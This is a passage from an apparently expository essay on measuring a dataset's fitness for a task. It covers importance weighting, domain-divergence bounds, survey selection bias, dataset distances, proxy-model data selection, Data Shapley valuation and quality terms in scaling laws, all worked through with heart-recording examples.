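| EMA framework | Data holder | Data user | Medicines regulator |
| Health Data Space label | Data holder | Data user | Public access bodies can check the label, not the user's judgement |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Developer | Developer | National authorities and, for some systems, independent assessors |
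| FDA draft guidance | Company that submits the evidence | The same company | FDA |

A developer who buys data may not know how the seller produced them. The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with firms that supply it with AI models, tools, services, components or processes, so that the developer gets the information needed to comply. The list does not mention datasets, so the company that buys dataset B would be wise to sign a contract that requires the clinic to explain its labels.

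Some health data holders do not let outsiders see individual records. Users then have to rely on summaries and documentation, and EMA acknowledges that this limits their ability to evaluate the data. A children's hospital in that position could not count the newborns in dataset B and would have to ask the holder to do it.

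## Can fitness be estimated by comparing the data with the place of use?

A hospital that can see a dataset's records, or a detailed summary of them, can compare them with its own patients' records before it trains a model. The simplest comparison counts patients by age. More ambitious methods compare the recordings themselves, with or without their diagnoses. Researchers in this area call the dataset the *source* and the deployment context the *target*.

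### Weighting the records

Suppose a clinic treats equal numbers of adults and children and wants to use dataset A, which has 9,000 adults and 1,000 children. The clinic can make each child count for more. *Importance weighting*, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to Shimodaira (2000), gives a record with features *x* the weight

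*w*(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*)/*p*_source(*x*),

where the two probabilities are how common such records are in the place of use and in the dataset. An adult gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a child gets 0.5/0.1 = 5.

The weights correct average scores. The imagined model that was right for 96% of adults and 60% of children scored 92.4% on records like those in A. With the weights, it scores 78%, which is the accuracy this clinic should expect. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a child counts more than a mistake on an adult.

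The drawback is that a few heavy records now have most of the influence. The *effective sample size* puts a number on this. *P3O* (2019) defines it as the number of records drawn directly from the target that would give an equally good estimate. The usual formula is

ESS = (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

For the mixed clinic, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 27,778, so the effective sample size is 100,000,000/27,778 = 3,600.

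| Place of use | Weight of an adult | Weight of a child | What dataset A is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with 90% adults | 1 | 1 | 10,000 records |
| Adult ward | 1.11 | 0 | 9,000 records |
| Clinic with equal numbers | 0.56 | 5 | 3,600 records |
| Children's hospital | 0 | 10 | 1,000 records |

Dataset B contains only children, so no weighting can make it suitable for an adult ward. The formula would divide by the share of adults in B, which is zero, and B has no adult recordings to weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) gives the general condition that every kind of case that occurs in the target must also occur in the source.

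The effective sample size doesn't reveal a breach of this condition. For the mixed clinic, each of B's 4,000 children gets a weight of 0.5, and the formula gives 2,000²/1,000 = 4,000. This is the maximum possible for 4,000 records, and better than A's result, even though B lacks half of the clinic's patients. B's average weight of 0.5 instead of 1 is a warning sign, but software that rescales all weights to average 1 would remove it.

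Matching on more features quickly shrinks the effective sample size. Suppose the mixed clinic also makes half of its recordings on a machine that produced only a tenth of A's recordings, regardless of age. The effective sample size drops to 0.36 × 0.36 × 10,000 = 1,296, and a third mismatch of the same size would leave 467. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* therefore recommends selecting features before weighting, though a dropped feature may turn out to matter.

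Weighting also makes the score sensitive to errors in very rare records. If ten of A's recordings came from newborns and a clinic expected a tenth of its patients to be newborns, each of the ten would get a weight of 100. One wrong label among them would then move the clinic's weighted score by one percentage point, compared with 0.01 points without weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the mathematical version of this problem, in which large weights on rare source records make weighted averages unstable.

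One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, dataset A is worth 8,000 records to the mixed clinic instead of 3,600, but children make up only 25% of the total weight instead of the 50% they should. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on things the user doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the data are.

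All of this assumes *covariate shift*, meaning the mix of inputs differs between source and target but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A child's trace that would be labelled "abnormal" in the dataset must also be labelled "abnormal" in the clinic.

### A limit on the error in the new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption. They considered a developer who has labelled data from the source but only unlabelled data from the target, like a hospital that has plenty of traces that nobody has yet diagnosed. For a yes-or-no task such as normal or abnormal, they proved that every model *h* of the chosen kind satisfies

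ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d* + λ,

apart from a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. (This λ has nothing to do with the power above.) On the left is the model's error rate in the target. The first term on the right is its error rate in the source, which the developer can estimate from labelled source data.

The second term, ½*d*, is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. It is the largest difference, between source and target, in how often any two models of the chosen kind disagree with each other. Labels play no part in it. To estimate a divergence, Ben-David and colleagues mix source and target inputs and train a separate classifier to tell which place each one came from. If the best such classifier is wrong about a share *a* of the source inputs and a share *b* of the target inputs, then

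½*d* = 1 − (*a* + *b*).

A classifier that can only guess has *a* + *b* = 1, so the divergence is zero.

If the classifier comparing dataset A with the children's hospital can tell children's traces from adults' perfectly, it assigns every child to the hospital. It is wrong about the 10% of A's recordings that come from children and about none of the hospital's, so the divergence term is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The theorem therefore rules out only error rates above 90%, while the imagined model is wrong about 40% of children. A large divergence is a reason to worry, but it predicts the error poorly.

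A small divergence can also mislead. The best classifier is usually too hard to compute, so people use a decent one, and a weak classifier makes the two places look more alike than they are.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single model can achieve. If λ is large, no single model works well in both places. Suppose dataset B's traces are exactly like those of the children's hospital, so the divergence is zero, but 6% of B's labels are wrong. On each mislabelled trace, any model must disagree with either B's label or the correct diagnosis, so λ is at least 6%. Wrong labels, a standard example of an intrinsic fault, therefore also add to the mismatch with the target. Even without labelling mistakes, λ increases if B's cardiologists call a harmless childhood irregularity "abnormal" and the hospital's cardiologists call it "normal".

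Nobody can work out λ from traces alone, because one of its two terms is an error rate against the hospital's own diagnoses. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) confirms that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. That seems reasonable when a spam filter moves to a new user, one of their examples, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but it is a less safe assumption for hospitals with different diagnostic habits.

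If the hospital can label a few of its own traces, it can also train on them. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that minimises a weighted average of errors on the target data (here, the hospital's traces) and errors on the source data. In their sentiment classification test, a well-chosen weighting beat both training on either dataset alone and weighting every record equally.

### What a non-random sample is worth

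Weights and divergences can only use features that someone recorded. Often what decides whether a person ends up in a dataset is something nobody wrote down. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, found an exact expression for the damage this does to an average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample, which is close to zero in a random sample. The formula is just algebra, so it assumes only that the answers are truthful.

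Setting the squared error equal to that of a simple random sample gives an effective sample size of about

*f*/((1 − *f*) × ρ²).

If the sample covers 1% of the population and ρ has a magnitude of 0.005, this comes to 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404. Meng estimated a correlation of about that size for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. One per cent of eligible voters was about 2.3 million people, so their answers gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

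Even a correlation of 0.005 can shift a poll by 2.5 percentage points. If the race is tied, and 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer compared with 1.05% of everyone else, this difference produces that correlation, and the poll will show Trump with 47.5%. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 4,000 recordings from a region with 400,000 children would also be equivalent to a random sample of about 400 if ρ were the same.

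Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample was recorded, so an outside figure is needed, such as an election result. The value of ρ also changes with the question. If doctors mostly record children who seem ill, a set of children's heart recordings might give an accurate average heart rate but a badly wrong rate of heart disease. Meng concludes that data quality is always quality "for a particular study", which makes ρ a measure of fitness.

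Big non-random datasets are sometimes the better choice. Meng compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the more accurate estimate as long as their ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's. The formula also applies only to averages. Meng left predictions about individuals for a sequel, so a model trained on 2.3 million records need not perform as if it had been trained on only 400.

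Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, had an outside figure to check against, namely official counts of American adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared three surveys:

| Survey | Typical responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
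| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10. The smallest survey did best because its organisers recruited people by postal address and gave internet access and tablets to those who lacked them. Its stated margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official counts may also have been inaccurate, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming errors of 5% and 10%.

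The surveys also provide a rare test of weighting. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by education, race, age and sex, and its weighted sample matched the population on education, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Its respondents must have differed from everyone else in ways the weights didn't capture. A hospital that weights dataset A by age and machine could also miss differences that affect its estimate.

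### Distances between datasets

Another approach is to boil the whole comparison down to one number, a distance that is small when a model trained on one dataset should do well on the other. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed one that takes labels into account. *Optimal transport* treats each dataset as a heap of earth and finds the cheapest way to reshape one heap into the other. The cost of moving record (*x*, *y*) onto record (*x*′, *y*′) is, in a common version,

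√(distance(*x*, *x*′)² + distance(*y*, *y*′)²).

The distance between two traces is fairly easy to measure. The distance between two labels is harder to define, since nothing in the words "dog", "cat" and "bird" makes two of them closer. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi represent each label by all the inputs that have it and compare these sets of inputs, again with optimal transport. If "abnormal" covers mostly fast heartbeats in one dataset and mostly slow ones in another, the two labels are far apart despite having the same name. This distance can detect some of the disagreements that a comparison of unlabelled traces misses, but only if the hospital has labelled traces of its own.

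They tested the distance on images of handwriting and clothing. For each pair of datasets, they trained a small network on one, adjusted it on the other and measured how much the first round of training had helped. Training first on a closer dataset helped more. Results on text were similar.

A retest gave weaker results. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster approximation because the exact method ran out of memory on the team's machines at around 30,000 records. On handwriting and clothing images, the distances from both methods had a correlation of about 0.40 with the accuracy lost by transferring a model. On text the correlation was 0.48, so distance accounted for about 23% of the variation. Both methods did better at comparing altered versions of a single image collection, with correlations of −0.70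 and −0.74 between distance and accuracy.

Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, ran a much larger comparison, with 23 measures, 16 image datasets and over 42,000 experiments. No existing measure did well throughout. Distances between datasets were fairly good at predicting how much a model gained from earlier training on the source dataset. When the task changed along with the images, they were misleading predictors of the model's final accuracy, probably because they don't account for how hard the new task is. A distance could give a hospital some help in choosing between datasets A and B for one fixed task, but it would not show whether the resulting model was safe to use.

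Sorkhei and colleagues' own measure did best. It uses a model already trained on the source to check whether target images that the model represents similarly have the same label. It too requires labels from the target.

For tables, the newest results look much stronger. *TabMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) adapted large pretrained networks to turn a whole labelled table into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between lists. For each of nine prediction tasks, it compared data from a familiar setting with data from a changed one. Ranking the tasks by distance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy, with correlations of 0.933 and 0.917 for the method's two versions. Other ways of summarising a table gave correlations from 0.850 down to −0.150, so the choice of summary matters a great deal.

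With only nine tasks, though, the figure of 0.933 has a rough 95% range of about 0.7 to 0.99, so its lead over 0.850 could be due to chance. The method also used up to 8,192 labelled records from each setting, and a hospital with that many labelled recordings of its own could test a finished model on them instead. The distance is more useful earlier, when the hospital is choosing among a dozen datasets and doesn't want to train a model on each one.

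### No sample yet, or an old one

Often there is no data from the place of use to compare with. A company may have to buy its training data before any hospital has signed a contract, or before engineers have finished the machine that will make the recordings. It can still compare the training data with a description of the place of use. National statistics on patients' ages are enough to calculate the weights in the first table, and a list of the conditions a hospital treats will show whether any are missing from the data. But calculating a divergence or a transport distance requires actual recordings from the place of use.

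Even a good sample goes out of date. If a clinic with 90% adults opens a children's wing and half of its patients are now children, dataset A drops from being worth 10,000 records to 3,600, although the file is unchanged. In the vaccine surveys, the change was harder to notice. Their errors were only a few percentage points in January 2021, but by May the Facebook survey's error had reached 17 points, with about as many people answering each week as before. A check in January would therefore have wrongly reassured its users.

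## Can fitness be measured by training a model on the data?

A hospital can measure how well a dataset suits its patients by training a model on the data and using the model's test score on those patients. This takes more work than comparing ages or traces, but it is more direct, and with a few thousand heart recordings the hospital could do it for every available dataset. Developers of language models, which learn from trillions of words, can rarely afford a full training run for each candidate dataset.

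### Quality as a property of the process

Sang Michael Xie's *What is data quality?* (2024) uses the score to define quality, which makes all quality task fitness. On this definition, data are good if a model trained on them does well at the tasks people will use it for, given a particular model, training procedure and *compute budget* (the amount of calculation available for training).

Xie then asks whether this quality belongs to a single document, a dataset, or something else. Suppose a program scores every page on the web, and the highest-scoring page exists in a million copies. A developer who selects the million best pages will get that page a million times, and a model trained on them will learn very little. Removing duplicates solves this extreme case, but what a page contributes still depends on the other pages in the set.

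Scoring whole datasets avoids that problem but brings in luck, because a second sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. Xie therefore assigns quality to the *data-generating process*, the whole procedure that produces a dataset, including collection and filtering:

quality of the process = E[score of a model trained on *D*],

where E is the average over the datasets *D* that the process could produce. The process can vary with the budget, since a developer who can afford less training may filter more strictly.

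An average over all the datasets a process might have produced is more useful to a company that can run the process again than to a hospital that buys one file. If the clinic's best cardiologist was away the month the clinic labelled dataset B, that dataset may be worse than the average.

When nobody knows how people will use a model, Xie suggests averaging over the likely tasks, models and training procedures. Suppose a model trained on dataset A is right for 96% of adults and 60% of children, as before, and one trained on dataset B is right for 50% of adults and 90% of children. If half of the expected uses are in children's hospitals, A averages 78% and B averages 70%. B does better once children's hospitals account for more than about 61% of uses. The average therefore requires a forecast of who the users will be, which the data don't contain. Xie admits that this forecast is very hard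 to make for *pretraining*, the first, general stage of training a language model, because no set of tests covers everything people may later want from the model.

### Changing only the data

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a testbed that separates the effect of the data from the effect of the model. It supplies 240 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each participant goes through four steps:

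1. Choose one of five scales, which fix the size of the model and the number of training tokens.
2. Select documents from the pool, or mix in text from elsewhere.
3. Train a model with the standard code and settings for that scale.
4. Run the model on 53 tests.

Since only the text differs, a difference in score must come from the text or from chance. Training involves some randomness, and Li and colleagues say they could not explore its effect sufficiently. The smallest model has 412 million *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and takes 26 hours to train on one H100, a powerful AI processor. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and takes up to 7,300 hours.

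One of the main scores averages 22 of the tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 34.2 when trained on C4 and 36.9 when trained on RefinedWeb, two existing cleaned-up versions of Common Crawl. Li and colleagues then applied a *quality filter*, a program that scores documents and keeps the top-scoring ones, to their own reproduction of RefinedWeb. This raised the score to 41.0.

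The testbed also shows how much the value of a text depends on the rest of the dataset. In a trial with smaller models, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books and other sources that people usually consider good. The score rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline, their own filtered dataset. The Wikipedia articles were equally accurate in both datasets, but in DCLM-Baseline they replaced more useful text.

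The choice of tests also matters. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were weaker at code and mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to their focus on language understanding. A developer who keeps adjusting a dataset to raise the same 53 scores may also end up with data that suit little beyond those tests. Xie calls this a form of leakage from the tests into training and recommends a second set of tests not used to choose the data.

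Li and colleagues checked for a cruder kind of leakage, in which test questions appear word for word in the training text. They removed passages that overlapped with MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and retrained the model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so copied questions do not seem to explain the good result. The check can't detect text that a developer chose because it resembles the questions.

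Which of two datasets looks better can depend on the training settings, even when both are tested with the same ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on DCLM-Baseline and on a variant with less repetition. They used two similar values of the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The original dataset produced the better model at the lower rate, but the variant did at the higher one.

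Their explanation starts from a single training step. The step changes the loss on the test data by about

−*ηa* + *η*²*c*,

where *η* is the learning rate. The number *a* measures how well the direction in which the dataset pushes the model agrees with the direction that would help on the test, and *c* depends on how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose one dataset has *a* = 10 and *c* = 40, and another has *a* = 8 and *c* = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.096 and the second by 0.079, so the first looks better. At 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.6 and the second by 0.7.

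Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare datasets using the best training settings for each. This is closer to how a company will use the data, since it would tune the settings before an expensive training run, but it multiplies the number of runs. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report experiments suggesting that the benefit of better data is largely independent of the settings. Both could be right, since a change of settings is more likely to reverse the ranking of two datasets when their results are close.

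### Small models as stand-ins

To save money, developers often train a *proxy model*, a small model whose score they use to predict how useful a dataset would be for a larger model. This works only if the datasets that are best for small models are also best for large ones.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this assumption on 25 datasets. On each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each size three times from different random starting points, though they stopped most of the repeat runs early. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. For every pair of datasets, they then checked whether the one that gave better results with small models also did so with the largest model, as measured by ten multiple-choice tests.

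Choosing between datasets by the results of models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs, or about 240 of the 300 pairs that 25 datasets make. Random guessing would get about 150 right. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the results from several small sizes and extending it to the largest. None gave better decisions for the same amount of compute, even though a curve, unlike a single small model, can in principle predict when one dataset will overtake another.

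The success rate depended on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models could predict which dataset would score higher with about 100,000 times less compute than the full run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the models were almost as large and as fully trained as the target. Prediction is hard when datasets produce similar scores or when repeat runs on the same dataset differ a lot. Even at 1 billion parameters, repeat runs on some datasets had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

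A small model may get nearly every programming problem wrong whichever dataset it was trained on, so counting correct answers doesn't show which dataset is better. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer can help, because that probability may still be higher after training on one dataset than on another. When Magnusson and colleagues used this measure, their success rate at picking the better dataset rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests. Using it did not help on two mathematics tests.

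Wang and colleagues object that this study used one fixed recipe for every dataset at a given size, so its top-ranked datasets might not stay on top after tuning. They compared 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. Small models trained at the usual learning rates predicted the resulting ranking only moderately well. Small models trained at roughly a tenth to a hundredth of those rates predicted it far better.

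| Study | Datasets | Parameters of small model | Parameters of large model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 412 million | 6.9 billion | Correlation of 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion | Correlation of 0.98 |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 | 150 million | 1 billion | About 80% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues, usual learning rates | 23 | 70 to 125 million | 774 million | Rank correlation below 0.75 |
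| Wang and colleagues, low learning rates | 23 | 70 to 125 million | 774 million | Rank correlation above 0.92 |

The rows use different measures of agreement, so their values are not directly comparable. For instance, agreement on 80% of pairs corresponds to about 0.6 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on counting pairs.

Low learning rates help because the *η*² term in the formula for a single step almost vanishes when *η* is tiny, so the ranking depends mainly on *a*, the agreement between the training data and the test data. Wang and colleagues describe this as a measure of how similar the two are from the network's point of view. The method therefore resembles the distances between datasets in the previous section, and it too needs a sample of the text or tasks that matter. A different sample could change the ranking of the 23 datasets.

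Neither study of proxy models tested a target model larger than 1 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Their results support using small models to discard clearly worse datasets, but can't establish that the datasets would rank the same for models a hundred or a thousand times the size.

### Dividing the credit among examples

A score for a whole dataset doesn't show which records contributed to it. The *leave-one-out* method tests this by removing one record, or one supplier's records, and measuring how far the score falls. But it undervalues data that is duplicated elsewhere in the dataset.

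Suppose clinics X and Y supply identical recordings and clinic Z supplies different ones. A model with no data scores 50% by guessing. Training on recordings from X, Y or both raises the score to 70%. Training on Z's recordings alone raises it to 60%, and combining them with those from X, Y or both raises it to 80%. Starting from all three clinics, removing only X or only Y doesn't change the score, because the other supplies the same recordings. Removing Z lowers it by 10 points. The method therefore assigns X and Y a value of zero each, although their recordings account for 20 of the 30 points gained.

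Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, borrowed a solution from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint reward among the players who earned it. It averages what a source adds over all the groups of other sources that it could join:

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ_S [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|).

Here *n* is the number of sources, *S* runs over every group that does not include source *i*, and *V*(*S*) is the score of a model trained on that group. C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of groups of the same size as *S*, so dividing by it gives every size equal weight. X adds 20 points to an empty group, nothing to Y, 20 to Z, and nothing to Y and Z together. X's value is (20 + 0/2 + 20/2 + 0)/3 = 10. Y and Z also get 10 each, and the three values add up to the full gain of 30 points.

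Ghorbani and Zou prove that the Data Shapley formula is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions. A source that never changes the score must get a value of zero. Two sources that always contribute equally must get the same value. If the score is a sum of parts, a source's value must be the sum of its values for those parts.

The drawback is the amount of computation, because each possible group of clinics needs its own model. Three clinics form eight groups, but 22 form more than four million. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) proposes faster approximations. Ghorbani and Zou's own shortcut adds the sources in a random order, records how much each one improves the score, and stops when further additions barely change it. It then repeats this with new random orders and averages the results.

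In Ghorbani and Zou's tests, mislabelled examples tended to get the lowest values, so checking records from the lowest value upwards found the errors early. That makes the method useful for finding an intrinsic fault, but a record with a low value isn't necessarily wrong. Ghorbani and Zou also valued patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting three cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre got a clearly negative value, so its records tended to make the model worse, even though every entry could have been correct. They suspect that the cause was an unusual mix of patients. Age was the best predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly.

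Ghorbani and Zou stress that these values depend on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data, so they are not universal. Yet *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that people increasingly treat Data Shapley as a standard tool for evaluating data quality, particularly in healthcare.

The choice of test records can change the values even when the task stays the same. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test inputs without changing the training data. They used a simple model that classifies each case by the labels of the most similar training records. The noise changed which records were most similar, and the values of the training records shrank towards zero, with fewer of them positive. A hospital that pays clinics according to these values could therefore pay them differently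 just because it recorded its test traces on a noisier machine. The paper's correction adjusts the values to match results from a clean test set, which the hospital may not have.

*Influence functions* are a cheaper alternative because they need only one trained model. They estimate how the test loss would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example *i* = −∇ℓ_test · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

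The two ∇ terms are the directions in which the test loss and the loss on example *i* rise fastest, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. An example is helpful (it has a negative influence on the loss) if learning from it also lowers the test loss. The formula includes the test loss, so these estimates depend on the test as much as Shapley values do. They are also approximations, and checking them requires retraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, that check took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

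### The better dataset changes with compute

The dataset that produces the better model in a short training run may not do so in a longer one. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that learn to match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and created a filtered set from the 10% whose captions best matched their images. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, models trained on the unfiltered set scored higher. By then, a model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair fewer than four times.

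Goyal and colleagues model this with a curve for the error *y* after *n* examples,

*y* = *an*^*b* + *d*,

where *a* and *d* are constants and *b* is negative. A more strongly negative *b* means that each new example reduces the error faster, so they call *b* the utility of the data. Repetition weakens it. When the model sees an example for the (*k* + 1)th time, the utility is

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/*τ*),

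where *τ* is the number of repetitions that halves it. The best tenth of the data began with *b* = −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth with −0.10. If *τ* were 4, the best tenth would be down to −0.09 by the fifth time through, and unseen examples from the fourth-best tenth would be more useful. In the experiment, the lines did cross after about four passes. For recognising objects in photographs, the fitted curves favour keeping the top 10% for up to 100 million training examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that.

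Evidence from language models is less uniform. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that the best filter cut-off showed no clear trend with compute across several model sizes and training lengths, after allowing for noise in the results.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found a strong effect when they trained models much further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. For a model with 15 million parameters, the full sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. It eventually beat all five for models with 330 million parameters or more.

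With a larger sample, unfiltered text needed more passes to outperform filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the full text overtook one trained on text selected by RefinedWeb's filters after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DataComp-LM's pool would beat training on the filtered version at around 10³⁰ calculations. That is about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest current pretraining runs, so their result is not yet a reason to stop filtering.

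They define the worth of a dataset as the lowest loss that anyone could reach with it:

*L*\*(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of loss(*D*, *M*, *N*),

where *M* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of training steps. This takes the compute budget out of the definition. It also brings the comparison closer to Blackwell's ideal user, who can ignore unhelpful data. Small models can't, while large ones with enough training apparently come closer to doing so. But *L*\* still depends on the text used for the test, and real developers have a budget.

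Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Curió-Edu 7B*, compared budgets and model sizes in one study. They took models that had learned mostly from English and trained them further on Portuguese web text. One version used 100 billion tokens of general text. The other used only the 10 billion tokens that a classifier had rated as educational or scientific, and went through them twice. For a comparison with equal compute, Almeida and colleagues also scored the general version after 20 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on more than 40 Portuguese tasks:

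| Parameters | Condition | General text | Educational text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Same budget of 20 billion tokens | 32.88 | 37.57 | +4.69 |
| 7 billion | All the available data | 34.61 | 37.57 | +2.96 |
| 1.1 billion | Same budget of 20 billion tokens | 13.01 | 13.70 | +0.69 |
| 1.1 billion | All the available data | 14.40 | 13.70 | −0.70 |

The educational text was better for the larger model under both conditions. For the smaller model, it was better when compute was the limit but worse when the available text was the limit. Almeida and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to benefit fully from selective data. The evidence is thin, because differences of 0.7 points could be chance and the two models started from different base models. The average also does not show that, with equal budgets, the educational text lowered the smaller model's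 mathematics score from 4.35 to 0.73, even though the filter favoured scientific and technical material.

The larger models did best on unfiltered text in Mohri and colleagues' study and on filtered text in Almeida and colleagues' study, but the two studies trained their models differently. Mohri and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, often with many passes over a small sample. Almeida and colleagues' larger model was already good at English and went through the general text only once. A rule such as "large models need less filtering" would have to specify how long the models are trained and what they have already learned.

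### A quality term in the scaling law

If the best dataset depends on model size, amount of data and quality, one formula might cover all three. Developers already use *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for quality:

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/(*D*^*β* *Q*^*γ*) + *E*.

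*N* is now the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Q* is the quality of the data, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. In the simplest version, *Q* is 1 minus the share of the data that is corrupt. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments, including *E*, the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become.

To test the formula, they deliberately damaged clean text and trained small models on it for two tasks, English-to-German translation and next-token prediction in English. For each task, they used three dataset sizes and seven levels of damage, and ran each combination three times. In the most damaged datasets, half of the samples had half of their tokens blanked out (for translation) or replaced at random (for prediction). The loss rose smoothly as *Q* fell, and the fitted *γ* was about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for prediction.

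Subramanyam and colleagues take values below 1 as a sign that models tolerate damage better than theory predicts. But the theory concerns the *effective* amount of data, the amount of clean data that would give the same loss. In their formula this is

*D* × *Q*^(*γ*/*β*),

so the exponent to compare with the theory is *γ*/*β*. With their fitted values it is about 0.69 for translation and 1.01 for prediction. For prediction, then, damaging half of the samples was about as harmful as throwing half of the dataset away, which is roughly what the simpler theory predicts.

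*Q* is arguably intrinsic when it depends only on the share of damaged samples. Anyone with the clean originals can calculate it without naming a task, and *γ* accounts for the task's effect. But someone still has to choose what to count and what to compare it with. In the most damaged datasets, half of the tokens in half of the samples were damaged, so *Q* is 0.5 by samples and 0.75 by tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues assumed that the undamaged text had a *Q* of 1, although it came from the web and surely contained faults.

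*γ* isn't a fixed property of the task either, because it changed with the learning rate. It was about 0.39 at the two middle learning rates tested, but 0.04 at a much lower rate and 0.18 at a higher one. *E* rose from 3.44 to 4.55 when the prediction models were tested on unfamiliar text. The training data and their *Q* had not changed, so most of the mismatch with the new text appeared in the formula as a higher *E*.

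Dataset A is larger and cleaner than dataset B, so it has a larger *D* and a higher *Q*. If both hospitals used this formula with the same constants for both datasets, it would predict a lower loss from A in the children's hospital as well as in the adult ward, because it doesn't include the patients' ages.

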